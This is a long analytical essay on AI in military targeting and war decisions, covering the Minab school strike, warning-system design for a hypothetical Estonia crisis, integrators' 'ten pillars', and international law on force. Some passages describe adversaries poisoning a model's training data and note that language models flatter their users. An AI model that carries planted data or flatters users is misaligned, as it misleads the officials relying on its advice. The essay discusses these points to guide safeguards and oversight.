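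The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The site later had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the DIA's record still labelled the building a military target, and Central Command's officers used that record to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a military inquiry's preliminary findings. The Times described those findings on 11 March in an article that the Oman Observer carried as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

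Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. In 2019 an analyst noted the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts later reviewed the building more than once without correcting the record. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against newer satellite images, and investigators could not at first explain why this had not happened.

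The last known check was in the targeting software, which displayed alerts that the intelligence on some Iranian sites was years old and needed to be verified again. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders ignored these alerts for "expediency", as they were in a hurry to provide targets for the start of the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

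Whether AI contributed is still disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. In September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the causes included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, the old record and the compressed schedule, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported that month in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

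These accounts may be compatible. Software can work correctly and still pass on a false record, and officers who rely on it may never look at the building. The record could also have misled officers who had no AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps. Military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

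AI could still have made such a mistake more likely by increasing the number of targets that people had to check. If one record in 200 is dangerously out of date, a list of 200 targets would contain about one such record, and a list of 1,000 would contain about five. With the same number of reviewers, each record on the longer list would also get a fifth of the attention. The Post's sources said that the volume of data and targets might have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for updates.

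If CNN's sources are right, commanders accepted the system's targets but dismissed its alerts about them, so automation bias alone doesn't explain their decisions. They probably did this because the targets helped them meet a deadline and the alerts made that harder. Better software might also have prevented the strike by comparing every target record with a recent image and blocking any that no longer matched until an analyst had checked it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get features of this kind because they rarely ask for them.

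The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report in April, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cohen found in July that the military had not ordered the usual final review, in which DIA analysts examine all the intelligence on a strike, including imagery. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Trump said that month, when asked about publishing the findings, that he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

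Without those findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven ranked the school as a target, who dismissed the alert or how long anyone spent looking at the site. An investigator could answer most of these questions from the system's logs, if the military kept them.

### Fast strikes and a stalled war

Cooper said in March that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He was describing operational speed, which is how quickly forces can find and hit targets. Strategic judgement is about whether hitting those targets will achieve what the government wants. Maven could count the radar stations American forces had destroyed, but no one could tell from that number whether Iran's leaders would surrender, fight on or close the strait.

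By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. He advised Trump to pause the strikes, and Trump did so on 24 July, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). *Missing Intelligence*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cites American assessments that Iran could still use up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers. In late November Khamenei's son was still in power, and few tankers were risking the strait.

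O'Connor's headline blames AI for this result. His best evidence comes from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Feldstein points out that targeting systems are built to generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't assess whether more strikes will bring success.

Other former officials told O'Connor that the software mostly did what people had programmed it to do and that the people could not keep up. For the war as a whole, this is more convincing than the headline. American leaders also mistook firepower for a route to victory in Vietnam, long before they had AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats Iran as another failure of strategic bombing, which AI did not prevent.

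*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, goes further and argues that nobody should rely on generative AI to plan a war or guess its outcome, because it has no robust model of the world, copes badly with new situations and flatters its users. Experiments on sycophancy support the last point. But the war did not test his broader argument, because there is no public evidence that anyone in the government asked a model whether attacking Iran would work.

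### Did AI influence the choice to attack?

The public record contains no AI forecast that reached Trump and no AI recommendation to go to war. The people known to have influenced him were advisers, officers, a senator and a foreign prime minister. A false alarm from an automated warning system does not seem to have started the war either. Defence officials told CNN that the intelligence did not support the administration's claim of an imminent Iranian threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Defense Officials Undercut 'Imminent Threat' Narrative*. If a warning system had reported that Iran was preparing an attack, the administration would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

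AI could still have influenced the decision indirectly. The military reportedly used Claude for intelligence assessment, so text it drafted may have ended up in a briefing. Nobody outside the government knows which assessments Claude worked on, or whether they made war look more attractive or less.

AI is more likely to have influenced the decision through the attack plan. The Journal reported that Pentagon presentations of more "decisive" options eventually persuaded Trump. If Maven made it possible to prepare strikes on 1,000 targets in a day, it helped create an option that looked quick and overwhelming. That option would have been especially appealing to a president who expected speed to bring victory, even if he had never heard of Maven.

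It isn't clear how the plan reached Trump. Axios reported on 23 February that Cooper, whose command was preparing the strikes, had not spoken to Trump since the crisis began. The Journal later named Cooper among the officers who had briefed the president several times. Both reports could be true if Cooper joined the meetings in the last few days before the war. Otherwise, Caine was presenting work that Cooper's staff had done partly with AI, and Trump may not have known which parts.

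Showing that this changed the decision would require the presentations, the AI output behind them and some evidence that Trump would have rejected a slower plan, none of which is public. He might well have attacked anyway. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, the operation in Venezuela had just succeeded, and Netanyahu was assuring him that Iran's government could fall.

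Trump also had good forecasts. His intelligence analysts doubted that an attack would change the regime, and Gabbard and Caine reportedly warned him about the strait. A more accurate AI forecast, or the memo that Claude later wrote for Alex de Waal, would have been another warning for him to set aside.

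## Should AI be brought into these decisions, and if so how?

Some critics think AI could make a government's decisions about war worse even when the AI's forecasts are good, because leaders who rely on it may lose the judgement they need to use any forecast well.

### What would count as success?

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) considers two principles from the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when war is morally acceptable. The first is that a state should not start a war it has little prospect of winning, and the second is that it should not use limited force, such as a single missile strike, if this is likely to grow into open war. Applying either principle requires estimating probabilities, which seems a natural job for AI. People have a poor record of making such estimates. In February 2022, for example,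 Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software also feels no fear or desire for revenge, both of which have driven states into reckless wars.

Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, still expects AI to make these judgements worse. One problem is that success means something different in each war. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering what Russia has taken since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Before a model can look for patterns in past wars, someone has to label each one a success or a failure, and the label depends on which aim they judge it by. Morale, willpower and luck also affect the outcome, and nobody has reliable figures for them.

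Renic is more worried that a government will focus on the figures it has and neglect other questions. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. He thinks software would have correctly predicted NATO's quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011, but the country then collapsed. Suppose planners had put the chance of defeating Gaddafi at 95% and the chance of a stable government afterwards at 30%. The chance of both would have been under 29%, yet a briefing on the "prospect of success" might have included only the 95% figure.

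The objection about missing data applies to people too, since the experts who misjudged Ukraine couldn't measure morale either. And governments made the mistakes in Vietnam and Libya without modern AI, so those wars aren't evidence that AI would have made the decisions worse. But Renic is probably right that a leader with a precise answer to the military question may be tempted to think he has answered the political one too, and nobody is required to ask for the second Libyan figure.

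He also warns of action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be at least as good. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive, even when they would do better to stand still. Software that offers a president three ranked strikes encourages the same habit. Its designers could partly correct this by always listing "wait" as an option, along with its likely consequences.

### Learning from a bad decision

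Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, took seven years to examine the decision to invade in 2003. It concluded that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives. The Ministry of Defence later wrote a handbook that encourages anyone involved in planning an operation to challenge it.

Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, fear that AI would make this kind of learning harder. New systems would reroute information, so existing review procedures might no longer fit. Some steps in the decision would become impossible to audit. Officials might write automation bias into their procedures, for example by shortening the time allowed to check a forecast. And because models learn from past data, they would be biased towards what states have done before. Erskine and Davis argue that a state weakened in these ways would also respond less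 to international norms of restraint, because it would be worse at examining its own conduct when others condemned it.

Each of these steps is plausible, but nobody has tested them in a government deciding on war. Some could also have the opposite effect. Witnesses at the Chilcot inquiry had to remember what they had thought years earlier, while a well-kept log would preserve the exact question an official asked, the evidence the software used and its answer. An inquiry could also rerun the saved model without one of the intelligence reports to see whether its answer changed, which isn't possible with a minister's judgment. The government would need to have kept a copy of the model, which for a commercial model would require a contract that allowed it.

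The argument about restraint is harder to assess, because a government may understand the rules on force and break them anyway. Erskine and Davis accept that a capacity to learn makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, so any effect of AI would be difficult to separate from the leader's own wishes.

### Three kinds of limited help

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who took part in the same project, looks for possible benefits, but only in systems that support people's thinking and leave the decision to them. She stops short of recommending their use. Erskine's report includes her warning that even these systems can weaken users' skills.

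Her first suggestion is to narrow the options. Staff with two hours can't work out ten plans in detail, but software could compare terrain, weather and available forces and pick the few most promising. The danger is that staff are unlikely to notice if the software leaves out a good option. For example, if it ranks responses to the build-up near Estonia by their military effect, it may drop a private message to Moscow. Staff could guard against this by reading the list of rejected options and adding at least one of their own.

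Vold also thinks AI could improve leaders' mental models, the simplified pictures of a situation that people reason with. A good diagram could show a minister how far the forty vehicles are from the border and how long reinforcements would take to arrive. This should work well for distances and times, because staff can check them, but a diagram of Moscow's intentions might look just as authoritative and be little more than a guess.

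The third suggestion is to monitor fatigue. A watch that tracks sleep and heart rate could show when a commander is too tired to judge well. This is probably the safest of the three suggestions because the device doesn't assess the enemy. But it collects sensitive data, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know that a country's leaders hadn't slept for two nights. A strict rota would provide much of the same benefit without collecting the data.

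In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that leaders may be morally at fault if they refuse AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect their own forces. He is writing about warfare in general, but before a war the argument applies best to tools with a proven benefit, such as software that finds out-of-date records. It applies poorly to a forecast of war that nobody can validate.

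Ashley Deeks offers a useful rule in Erskine's report: states should not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. Developers can test whether software counts vehicles more accurately than analysts do, because someone can check the photographs, but they can't run such a test for decisions to go to war. Her rule would therefore allow a government to automate the counting if the software proved more accurate, but not the decision to go to war. Deeks adds that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

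Forecasts and summaries fall between these extremes, and a government can reasonably use them if it limits what actions they may trigger. Benjamin Zala of Monash University, another member of the project, sees such limits as the key to using AI in early warning. He would prioritize tasks such as working out how forces can evade an incoming attack, because a mistake in that work might waste fuel or disrupt a patrol but is much less likely to start a war.

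### The people between developers and users

Suppose a defence minister asks for software that "warns of an attack on Estonia". A developer can't build it until someone decides whether a cyberattack counts, how many days' warning the minister needs and how many false alarms he will tolerate. The minister may not realise that these choices exist, and the developer may not know why they matter, so integrators have to settle them with both people.

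Müller and colleagues describe how AI should be brought into these decisions. Political and military leaders first discuss a problem that technology might solve. Integrators join early, explain what is feasible and help developers and users write the specification. Developers then build the system with data from the intelligence services, and test and revise it. Integrators fit it into the existing decision process, check that it complements other intelligence and train the users, whose comments lead to further changes. Afterwards, someone has to maintain the system, manage updates and prepare for a shutdown.

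Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, security specialists or interface designers. They work between developers and users, in what Müller and colleagues call a "sandwich position". Developers usually have little training in politics or military affairs, while users have often studied law, history or social science and know little about software. Integrators need to understand both groups well enough to notice when they are using the same word for different things. People rarely notice integrators' work when it goes well. According to an earlier version of Müller and colleagues' paper, when a system fails, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

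Müller and colleagues' best historical example is Japanese naval codes. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that the island was short of water, and a Japanese message soon said the same of AF. This confirmed that Midway was the target of the coming attack. Müller and colleagues think better training would have taught Japanese officers to vary their codewords. That might have helped, but the Americans could read the letters "AF" only because they had already broken much of the code. Good integration can't make an unsound tool reliable, including a warning model with too few wars to learn from.

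### When the user is the minister

In most organisations, an integrator can insist that staff follow a procedure. But an integrator on a temporary contract may find it hard to tell a president that he is misusing a system. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators may stay silent about problems, and that powerful users can overrule or dismiss them. They compare this with the US Congress buying Abrams tanks that the army didn't want.

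The imbalance can also favor integrators. If only three people know how to maintain a warning system, they have considerable influence over a government that depends on it. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators should use this influence to change decisions about war. Doing so secretly would be dangerous, since nobody elected them. An integrator should be able to refuse to certify a system as fit for use and give written reasons, but shouldn't adjust the system's forecasts to influence a minister.

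The Signal leak of March 2025 is their example of leaders adopting a tool without any integration. Senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an upcoming military operation in Yemen, and one of them accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to the group. The official's iPhone had saved Goldberg's number under another person's name after an automatic contact suggestion. Goldberg followed the discussion as it happened and later reported on it.

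The weak points were an ordinary phone that updated its contacts automatically and a group that had no procedure for confirming its members. Signal's encryption didn't fail, and nobody hacked it. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have noticed the risk. That is probably right, but the officials already had secure government systems and chose a more convenient app, so an integrator's advice might not have changed their choice.

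If the approved AI system is slow or refuses too many questions, a minister's aide could easily turn to a public chatbot instead, since language models are cheap, familiar and available on any phone. Integrators therefore have to make the approved system pleasant enough to use, even though some safeguards will slow it down.

### The ten pillars

Müller and colleagues organise the integrators' work into ten "pillars", which they adapted from a guide to ethics for mathematicians. They apply them to an imaginary government that wants to use a ready-made language model for summaries, translation, analysis and recommendations about war. These are the main questions, in simplified form:

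| Pillar | What an integrator should ask |
|---|---|
| 1. Initialisation | Should the government use this model for this purpose at all? |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Who made it, who will use it, and which countries does it understand badly? |
| 3. Handling data and development | What was in its training data, and could someone have planted material there? |
| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | How far can further training make it suitable? |
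| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution | Is it reliable enough and still easy to use? |
| 6. Communication and documentation | What do users need to know, and what should the logs record? |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | How would anyone discover that its advice was wrong? |
| 8. Explainability and safe AI | What must users understand, and who watches for changes? |
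| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | Whose values and interests does it favour? |
| 10. Emergency response strategies | What happens if it fails or recommends an unnecessary war? |

The first pillar matters most because the answer to whether a government should use AI may be no. An integrator might recommend building a model in-house or keeping the existing process without one. The other nine pillars help a government use a system well, but they could make a bad idea look respectable if officials skip the first.

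Some problems are hard to fix once a government has bought a model. Müller and colleagues describe how an adversary could create millions of web pages that read "never attack country X", hoping developers will include them in training data. In Erskine's report, Sarah Logan of the Australian National University points out that intelligence agencies can't easily inspect a commercial model's data for such interference. She adds that much online text is in English, which may leave a model with a poor understanding of non-English-speaking countries. Further training on secret documents could help, but it makes fairly small adjustments, and most of a model's behaviour comes from its original training.

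The ninth pillar covers domestic as well as foreign politics. Voters might object to a foreign model, so ministers could refuse to use it officially but consult the public version in private. The model would then still influence their decisions, but without the official version's safeguards or logs.

### Falsifiability and feedback

A government usually can't find out whether a warning of war was right, but it can check parts of the argument behind it. Müller and colleagues suggest configuring the model to support its recommendations with facts that people can verify. For example, if the model bases a forecast on fuel deliveries to a Russian base, an analyst can look for the fuel trucks. These checks would expose some bad arguments, although a forecast based on true facts can still be wrong.

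Feedback is a separate problem, because the government's own actions change the evidence. Suppose the Estonian system gives a 38% chance of attack, NATO sends reinforcements, and Russia then moves more troops to the border. If the software treats this movement as three times as common before an attack as at other times, its estimate rises to 65%. But Russia might have responded to the reinforcements the same way whether or not it planned to attack. In that case the movement is almost no evidence of its plans, and the estimate should stay near 38%. Integrators can reduce this error by giving the system a record of NATO's own movements, which intelligence staff may not routinely receive.

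Russia may have similar software, and each system could treat the other side's response as new evidence of hostility. Müller and colleagues propose finding out whether opponents use such systems, perhaps through espionage, and adding "action rate limiters" to slow any escalation. For example, NATO could require a day's pause and one new piece of independent evidence before it took a second step on the software's advice. An attacker who knew the rule could exploit the delay, so protective measures such as moving people out of danger would need an exemption.

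They also mention a slower form of feedback. Developers may train later models on records of decisions that earlier models influenced. A mistaken forecast that led to a mobilisation could then enter the data as an example of a real threat.

### Explanations and updates

Integrators should choose explanation methods that advisers can use, and test them before a crisis. Müller and colleagues note that research on explainable AI often assumes that users have good technical knowledge, which a foreign minister may lack.

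A supplier may also update the underlying model, which could change how a warning or format that staff rely on behaves. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude during 2026 was an extreme case, but even a routine update could change how often a system raises an alarm. A government can ask its supplier to keep one version fixed, then rerun the same tests before accepting a new one. It must weigh the stability of the old version against the security fixes that version may lack.

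### When the system fails

For emergencies, Müller and colleagues recommend that the model never be able to act alone and that officials have one central way to shut it down. Several people should independently verify the facts before the government launches an attack based on the model's advice. The government should also have diplomatic channels and a policy for compensating victims ready in case the attack proves unjustified.

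These precautions are sensible, but at least one of the people checking should start from the original images or intercepts without having seen the forecast.

They also suggest fitting the weapons used in an initial attack with a way to stand down or self-destruct. Crewed bombers can already turn back. A missile that self-destructs on command might let a government correct a mistake. But an enemy would try to steal or imitate the signal, and it may fire back before it learns that the attack has been called off. Adding a check before launch is much safer.

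The pillars are a good checklist, but there is no direct evidence that they make decisions about war safer. Müller and colleagues report that people have used the pillars in industry, research and teaching. Their military example is hypothetical, and their ratings of what developers, integrators and users tend to understand come from their own experience.

### Preparing a warning system for Estonia

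No government has published a trial of a warning system that went through all of these checks. A plan for Estonia would therefore have to start small, with a written agreement on what the software is for. The software might count vehicles, compare the counts with earlier weeks and estimate the chance of an attack within thirty days. The agreement would define "attack" and rule out using the software to recommend a strike or change the readiness of any forces. It would also list the actions an alarm may prompt, such as ordering new images or calling Moscow.

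LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the president to submit a similar description of certain American government systems to Congress for approval. The description would include authorised users, permitted and prohibited uses, and planned safeguards. The same headings would suit a military specification, even in a country where parliament had no vote on it.

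Developers could then test the system on past crises. These should include military build-ups that didn't lead to war, such as Russia's near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and the long standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. A language model's training data may already include how these crises ended, so the test is more useful for a statistical model trained without them.

Even if the system caught all ten attacks in the test, that wouldn't show that it rarely misses them. A system that misses 26% of attacks would still catch all ten about one time in 20, so a miss rate that high couldn't be ruled out. Wars between states are so rare that the developers can't simply collect more cases.

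False alarms are easier to measure. If the developers promise no more than one in every 10,000 quiet days, they would need about 30,000 quiet days without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of keeping that promise. That would take 82 years at one border but only about four at 20 borders, where the system could run without sending its results to leaders. This assumes that false alarms at different borders are independent, which isn't quite true, since a bad software update could cause alarms at all 20 on the same morning.

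Developers should also test the system with deliberate faults. They could recreate the false alarm of November 1979 by having one source report a mass attack while the satellites detect nothing. They could also copy one report into three files and see whether the estimate rises.

### Exercises with the people who will decide

Companies often use A/B testing, which compares two versions of a screen by showing each to thousands of people, but the method is nearly useless for a system with six users. Suppose three leaders see version A and three see version B, and everyone in the first group spots a false alarm while no one in the second does. Even if the version made no difference and the same three leaders would have spotted it on either screen, there is still a one in 20 chance that random assignment put all three in the first group. Leaders also leave office, so a screen designed around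 one president may not suit the next.

Developers can get better statistics by testing hundreds of officers and officials as stand-ins for leaders. But they may behave differently from leaders, just as West Point cadets behaved differently from the public. The leaders themselves should take part too, mainly to practise and to reveal problems nobody expected. For example, a test might show that the president never looks at the second page, or that the foreign minister reads "38%" as the system's confidence in its sensors.

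Some exercises should include a confident but wrong forecast, and a correct one that contradicts what the leader wants to do. Renic would also look for "suffocation points", where people can no longer reason morally or override the system. Erskine's report includes Renic's suggestion of using virtual reality to vary how long people have to decide. A team could face the same crisis three times, with two hours, 30 minutes and seven minutes to decide, while observers note when its members stop asking where the evidence came from.

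Advisers should be trained too. Davis calls for "experts-in-the-loop": people who know the country, the military or the intelligence should take part in the decision alongside technicians who know the software. She would give these experts basic technical training and keep assessing their expertise in their own fields. In a decision about Estonia, a specialist on the Russian army would need to know how the model makes its estimate and also keep making estimates without it.

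Renic wants to leave "slack" in the process, meaning time to deliberate that an efficiency expert might remove. He compares over-optimised decisions with the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. If software finishes an assessment three hours early, a government could reserve one of those hours for discussion before anyone proposes a response.

### Keeping disagreement and a fallback

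Analysts should record their own estimates before they see the software's. The pathologists who saw an AI estimate moved about halfway towards it, so an opinion written afterwards is no longer independent. A minister could then read that the software puts the chance of attack at 38% and three analysts put it at 10%, 15% and 40%. The minister would learn much more from these separate estimates than from an agreed figure of 30%, especially if the analyst at 10% explains that the vehicles belong to a unit that trains there every spring.

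Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo wants governments to assign staff to provide such disagreement. In Erskine's report, he recommends that Australia add a "challenge function" to its strategic assessment staff, focused on intelligence produced with AI's help. He stresses that officials should build the habit of challenge before a crisis. Britain's defence ministry has had an office for assessment and challenge since 2022.

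Official challengers can be wrong too. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outside experts, Team B, write a competing assessment of Soviet power. Team B was more alarmed than the agency, and later evidence showed that it had exaggerated several Soviet capabilities. A challenge office should therefore circulate its own forecasts within government and record how accurate they turn out to be, so that ministers can tell useful dissent from a habit of assuming the worst. It should also challenge forecasts that no attack is coming.

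Staff need regular practice at working without AI if they are to have a fallback. For one week every few months, they could switch off the Estonian system and prepare the daily assessment from images, reports and telephone calls. This would show whether they still had enough people and the right skills, and which parts of the work took too long without the system. If they could no longer produce an assessment, they would have come to depend on the software without anyone having decided that they should.

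The agreement should also set grounds for withdrawing the system, and these should be settled before a crisis, when nobody has a stake in the outcome. One ground could be the number of false alarms. If the system meets the promised rate, it should raise fewer than one a year across all 20 borders. Chance alone would produce four or more in less than one year in 100, so a fourth in the same year should take the system out of use until developers find the cause. Other grounds could be a change to the model that the supplier didn't report, evidence that an enemy had planted data, or a user who repeatedly went beyond the agreed purposes. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams similarly recommend naming in advance the events that require a new risk assessment.

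### Who could withdraw it?

The minister who asked for an AI system may be the person least willing to see it withdrawn. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator and see the control of nuclear technology as a possible starting point. Mitja Sienknecht, one of Müller's co-authors, proposes an AI oversight body that would advise on decisions to use force. According to Erskine's report, the body would include developers, integrators, decision-makers, experts in law, ethics and technology, and people from civil society. It would sit alongside the military hierarchy and have strong links to the political, legal and economic systems.

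Sienknecht argues in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* that such a body would also help people take responsibility for what an AI system does, since the system can't. More immediately, it would give integrators somewhere to take a problem when a minister refused to listen. But the body would only advise, and a minister could ignore it as easily as they could ignore an integrator. Its civilian members would also need access to secrets that governments rarely share.

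Osonde Osoba of the RAND Corporation raises a different objection in Erskine's report. Inefficient oversight could slow a state's decisions so much that it weakens deterrence, because an adversary might expect to strike before the state responds. This is a good reason to keep a committee out of a missile warning that lasts half an hour, but not to skip reviews in the months before, when no immediate decision is needed.

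Oversight would therefore work best as a licence that expires. The oversight body could approve the Estonian system for one year, after which the software would lose access to the briefing process unless the body renewed it. A new defence minister would have to complete an exercise before using the system. An integrator worried about the system would only have to persuade the body not to renew it, and the minister would have to justify keeping it.

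## What do law and policy require, and who answers for a mistaken war?

No treaty requires a government to test or license software that warns of war. International law limits the use of force itself, so a state that strikes first on a mistaken warning has to justify the strike, whatever advice it received.

### The ban on force

For centuries states could lawfully settle their disputes by war. This began to change with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war as an instrument of national policy (Hathaway and Patrick, *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, 2025). Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has forbidden states to use or threaten force against one another's territory or political independence.

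A state may still use force with the UN Security Council's authorisation, with the consent of the country where it acts, or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding, adds two tests. Force must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning no greater than stopping it requires.

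Governments disagree about whether a state can lawfully use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say it cannot. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and they usually cite an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Some governments, including the American one, now interpret imminence more loosely and consider whether they would get another chance to stop the attack.

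Suppose NATO bombs the forty vehicles near Estonia because its software gives a 79% chance that Russia will attack within thirty days. The software has counted one satellite pass twice, and the vehicles are on an exercise. The strike would almost certainly be illegal, even if the 79% were correct. An attack that may come some time in the next month isn't imminent in Webster's sense, and force isn't necessary while NATO can still reinforce Estonia or call Moscow. Even on the looser view, NATO would have to show that it was about to lose its last chance to prevent the attack.

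*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes machine learning as a way to predict likely outcomes and weigh the risks of competing choices. International law sets no probability above which a state may strike. But lawyers need estimates like these to judge whether a threat is imminent and force is necessary, so a minister may be tempted to treat a forecast as a legal conclusion. Erskine calls this the "risk of predicted permissibility", in which the software adds unwarranted certainty to a difficult judgement and makes war seem easier to justify.

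### An honest mistake

A missile warning is a harder case. Suppose a government's screens show 200 incoming missiles, and it fires at the launch sites within ten minutes. It was defending itself if the missiles were real, but lawyers disagree about whether it broke the law if they weren't.

On a strict reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that goes to war because it wrongly believes it is under attack breaks the law, because no armed attack occurred. Other lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, judged on what the government knew at the time. The best-known precedent is Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The United States suggested afterwards that a mistaken belief in an attack might not make a state legally responsible, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other countries seemed to agree. The International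 Court of Justice never ruled on the case, because Iran and the United States settled it in 1996. The case is also a weak precedent for starting a war, since the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a reasonable mistake as an excuse, but only for on-the-spot reactions with no time to deliberate. NATO could not use that excuse over Estonia because it had days to find the double counting.

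If the law excuses mistakes, both countries could be fighting lawfully in a war that began with a computer fault, because the country that the missiles hit has suffered a real attack and may defend itself. A strict rule would avoid this and give governments more reason to test their software. But it would probably do little to restrain a leader who believes that missiles are coming, because that leader doesn't expect to be proved wrong.

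On a strict reading of the law, AI makes little difference to whether going to war is legal, as some lawyers think, because legality depends on whether an armed attack took place, not on how a government came to believe in one. If the law excuses reasonable mistakes, however, a court would have to examine how the government tested the software and what it did to check the warning.

### Deeks's three scenarios

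Ashley Deeks has worked out what this could mean in three cases, which Erskine and Miller list as the flawed, the poisoned and the competitive system. In each case, a country called State A has built armed underwater vehicles to fire on their own if they detect an attack.

In the flawed case, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's waters, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles misclassify the passage as the start of an attack and sink both ships. The cause could be poor training data, weak testing or excessive sensitivity to threats, and the developers may never find out which.

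In the data-poisoning case, State B secretly corrupts the data State A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers from State C for a warship, then fire at the ship and at a naval centre on State C's territory. If State B interfered before State A tested the vehicles, State A is probably responsible, because good security and testing should have revealed the problem. If State B hacked the vehicles after testing, State A might plead force majeure, an unforeseeable event beyond its control. If State B could foresee that the vehicles might fire, it could be responsible for the attack on State C. State A would have to contact State C at once, and perhaps hand over technical evidence of the hacking, to persuade it not to retaliate.

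Two automated systems could also start a chain reaction in a disputed strait. For example, State A's vehicles might probe State B's vehicles with sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, State A's fire warning shots, and State B's then sink State A's vehicles. The United States doesn't regard warning shots as a use of force, so neither side's programming would be plainly illegal. Deeks thinks such an encounter might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when these vehicles were rare, but that states should now expect it.

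She tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. This means training the system on enough good data, testing it in realistic conditions and reviewing its legality. She would add a demand for very high confidence in its performance, attacks by friendly hackers and trials against a rival system. If governments think that reasonable states needn't go so far, she wants them to adopt a higher standard, an "abundance of caution". The choice of standard affects the result:

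| Scenario | Reasonable care | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | State A may escape responsibility if it can prove that it took reasonable precautions | State A probably broke the law, since harder testing should have found the fault |
| Poisoned system | Depends on when State B interfered and how well State A had protected the vehicles | State A probably broke the law, unless its security was very strong and nobody could have expected the hack |
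| Competing systems | Both states probably acted unreasonably | The same, with less room for doubt |

Deeks presumes that the flawed case would have the same outcome if a decision-support system had led State A to use force. But the standard is harder to apply to advice. Engineers can test an underwater vehicle by sailing it past hundreds of friendly ships, but there are too few wars to show with high confidence that a forecast of war is accurate. A reasonable government would therefore have to rely less on the system's record and more on its own checks. An adviser who never asked where the ally's report came from would struggle to defend the double counting as a reasonable mistake.

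In Erskine's report, Deeks recommends that allies state publicly which standard they accept. If governments settle this before an accident, the country that was hit is more likely to see the strike as an error and less likely to respond by going to war.

### Do weapons reviews cover advice?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Deeks's underwater vehicles clearly need a review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises needs one.

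The argument for reviewing software that recommends targets is that "means or method" covers more than weapons, and such software affects how an army fights. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that autonomous weapons and decision support systems can be hard to tell apart in use, and that over-reliance can turn a person into a "passive approver". If only weapons needed a review, a state could avoid one by adding an officer who simply approves the system's recommendations.

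The argument against legal review of decision-support systems is that they do no harm until a person acts on their output. The same is true of maps and spreadsheets, and a broad reading of the review requirement could cover much of a ministry's office software. A sensible rule would be to review software that recommends particular attacks, whatever its developers call it.

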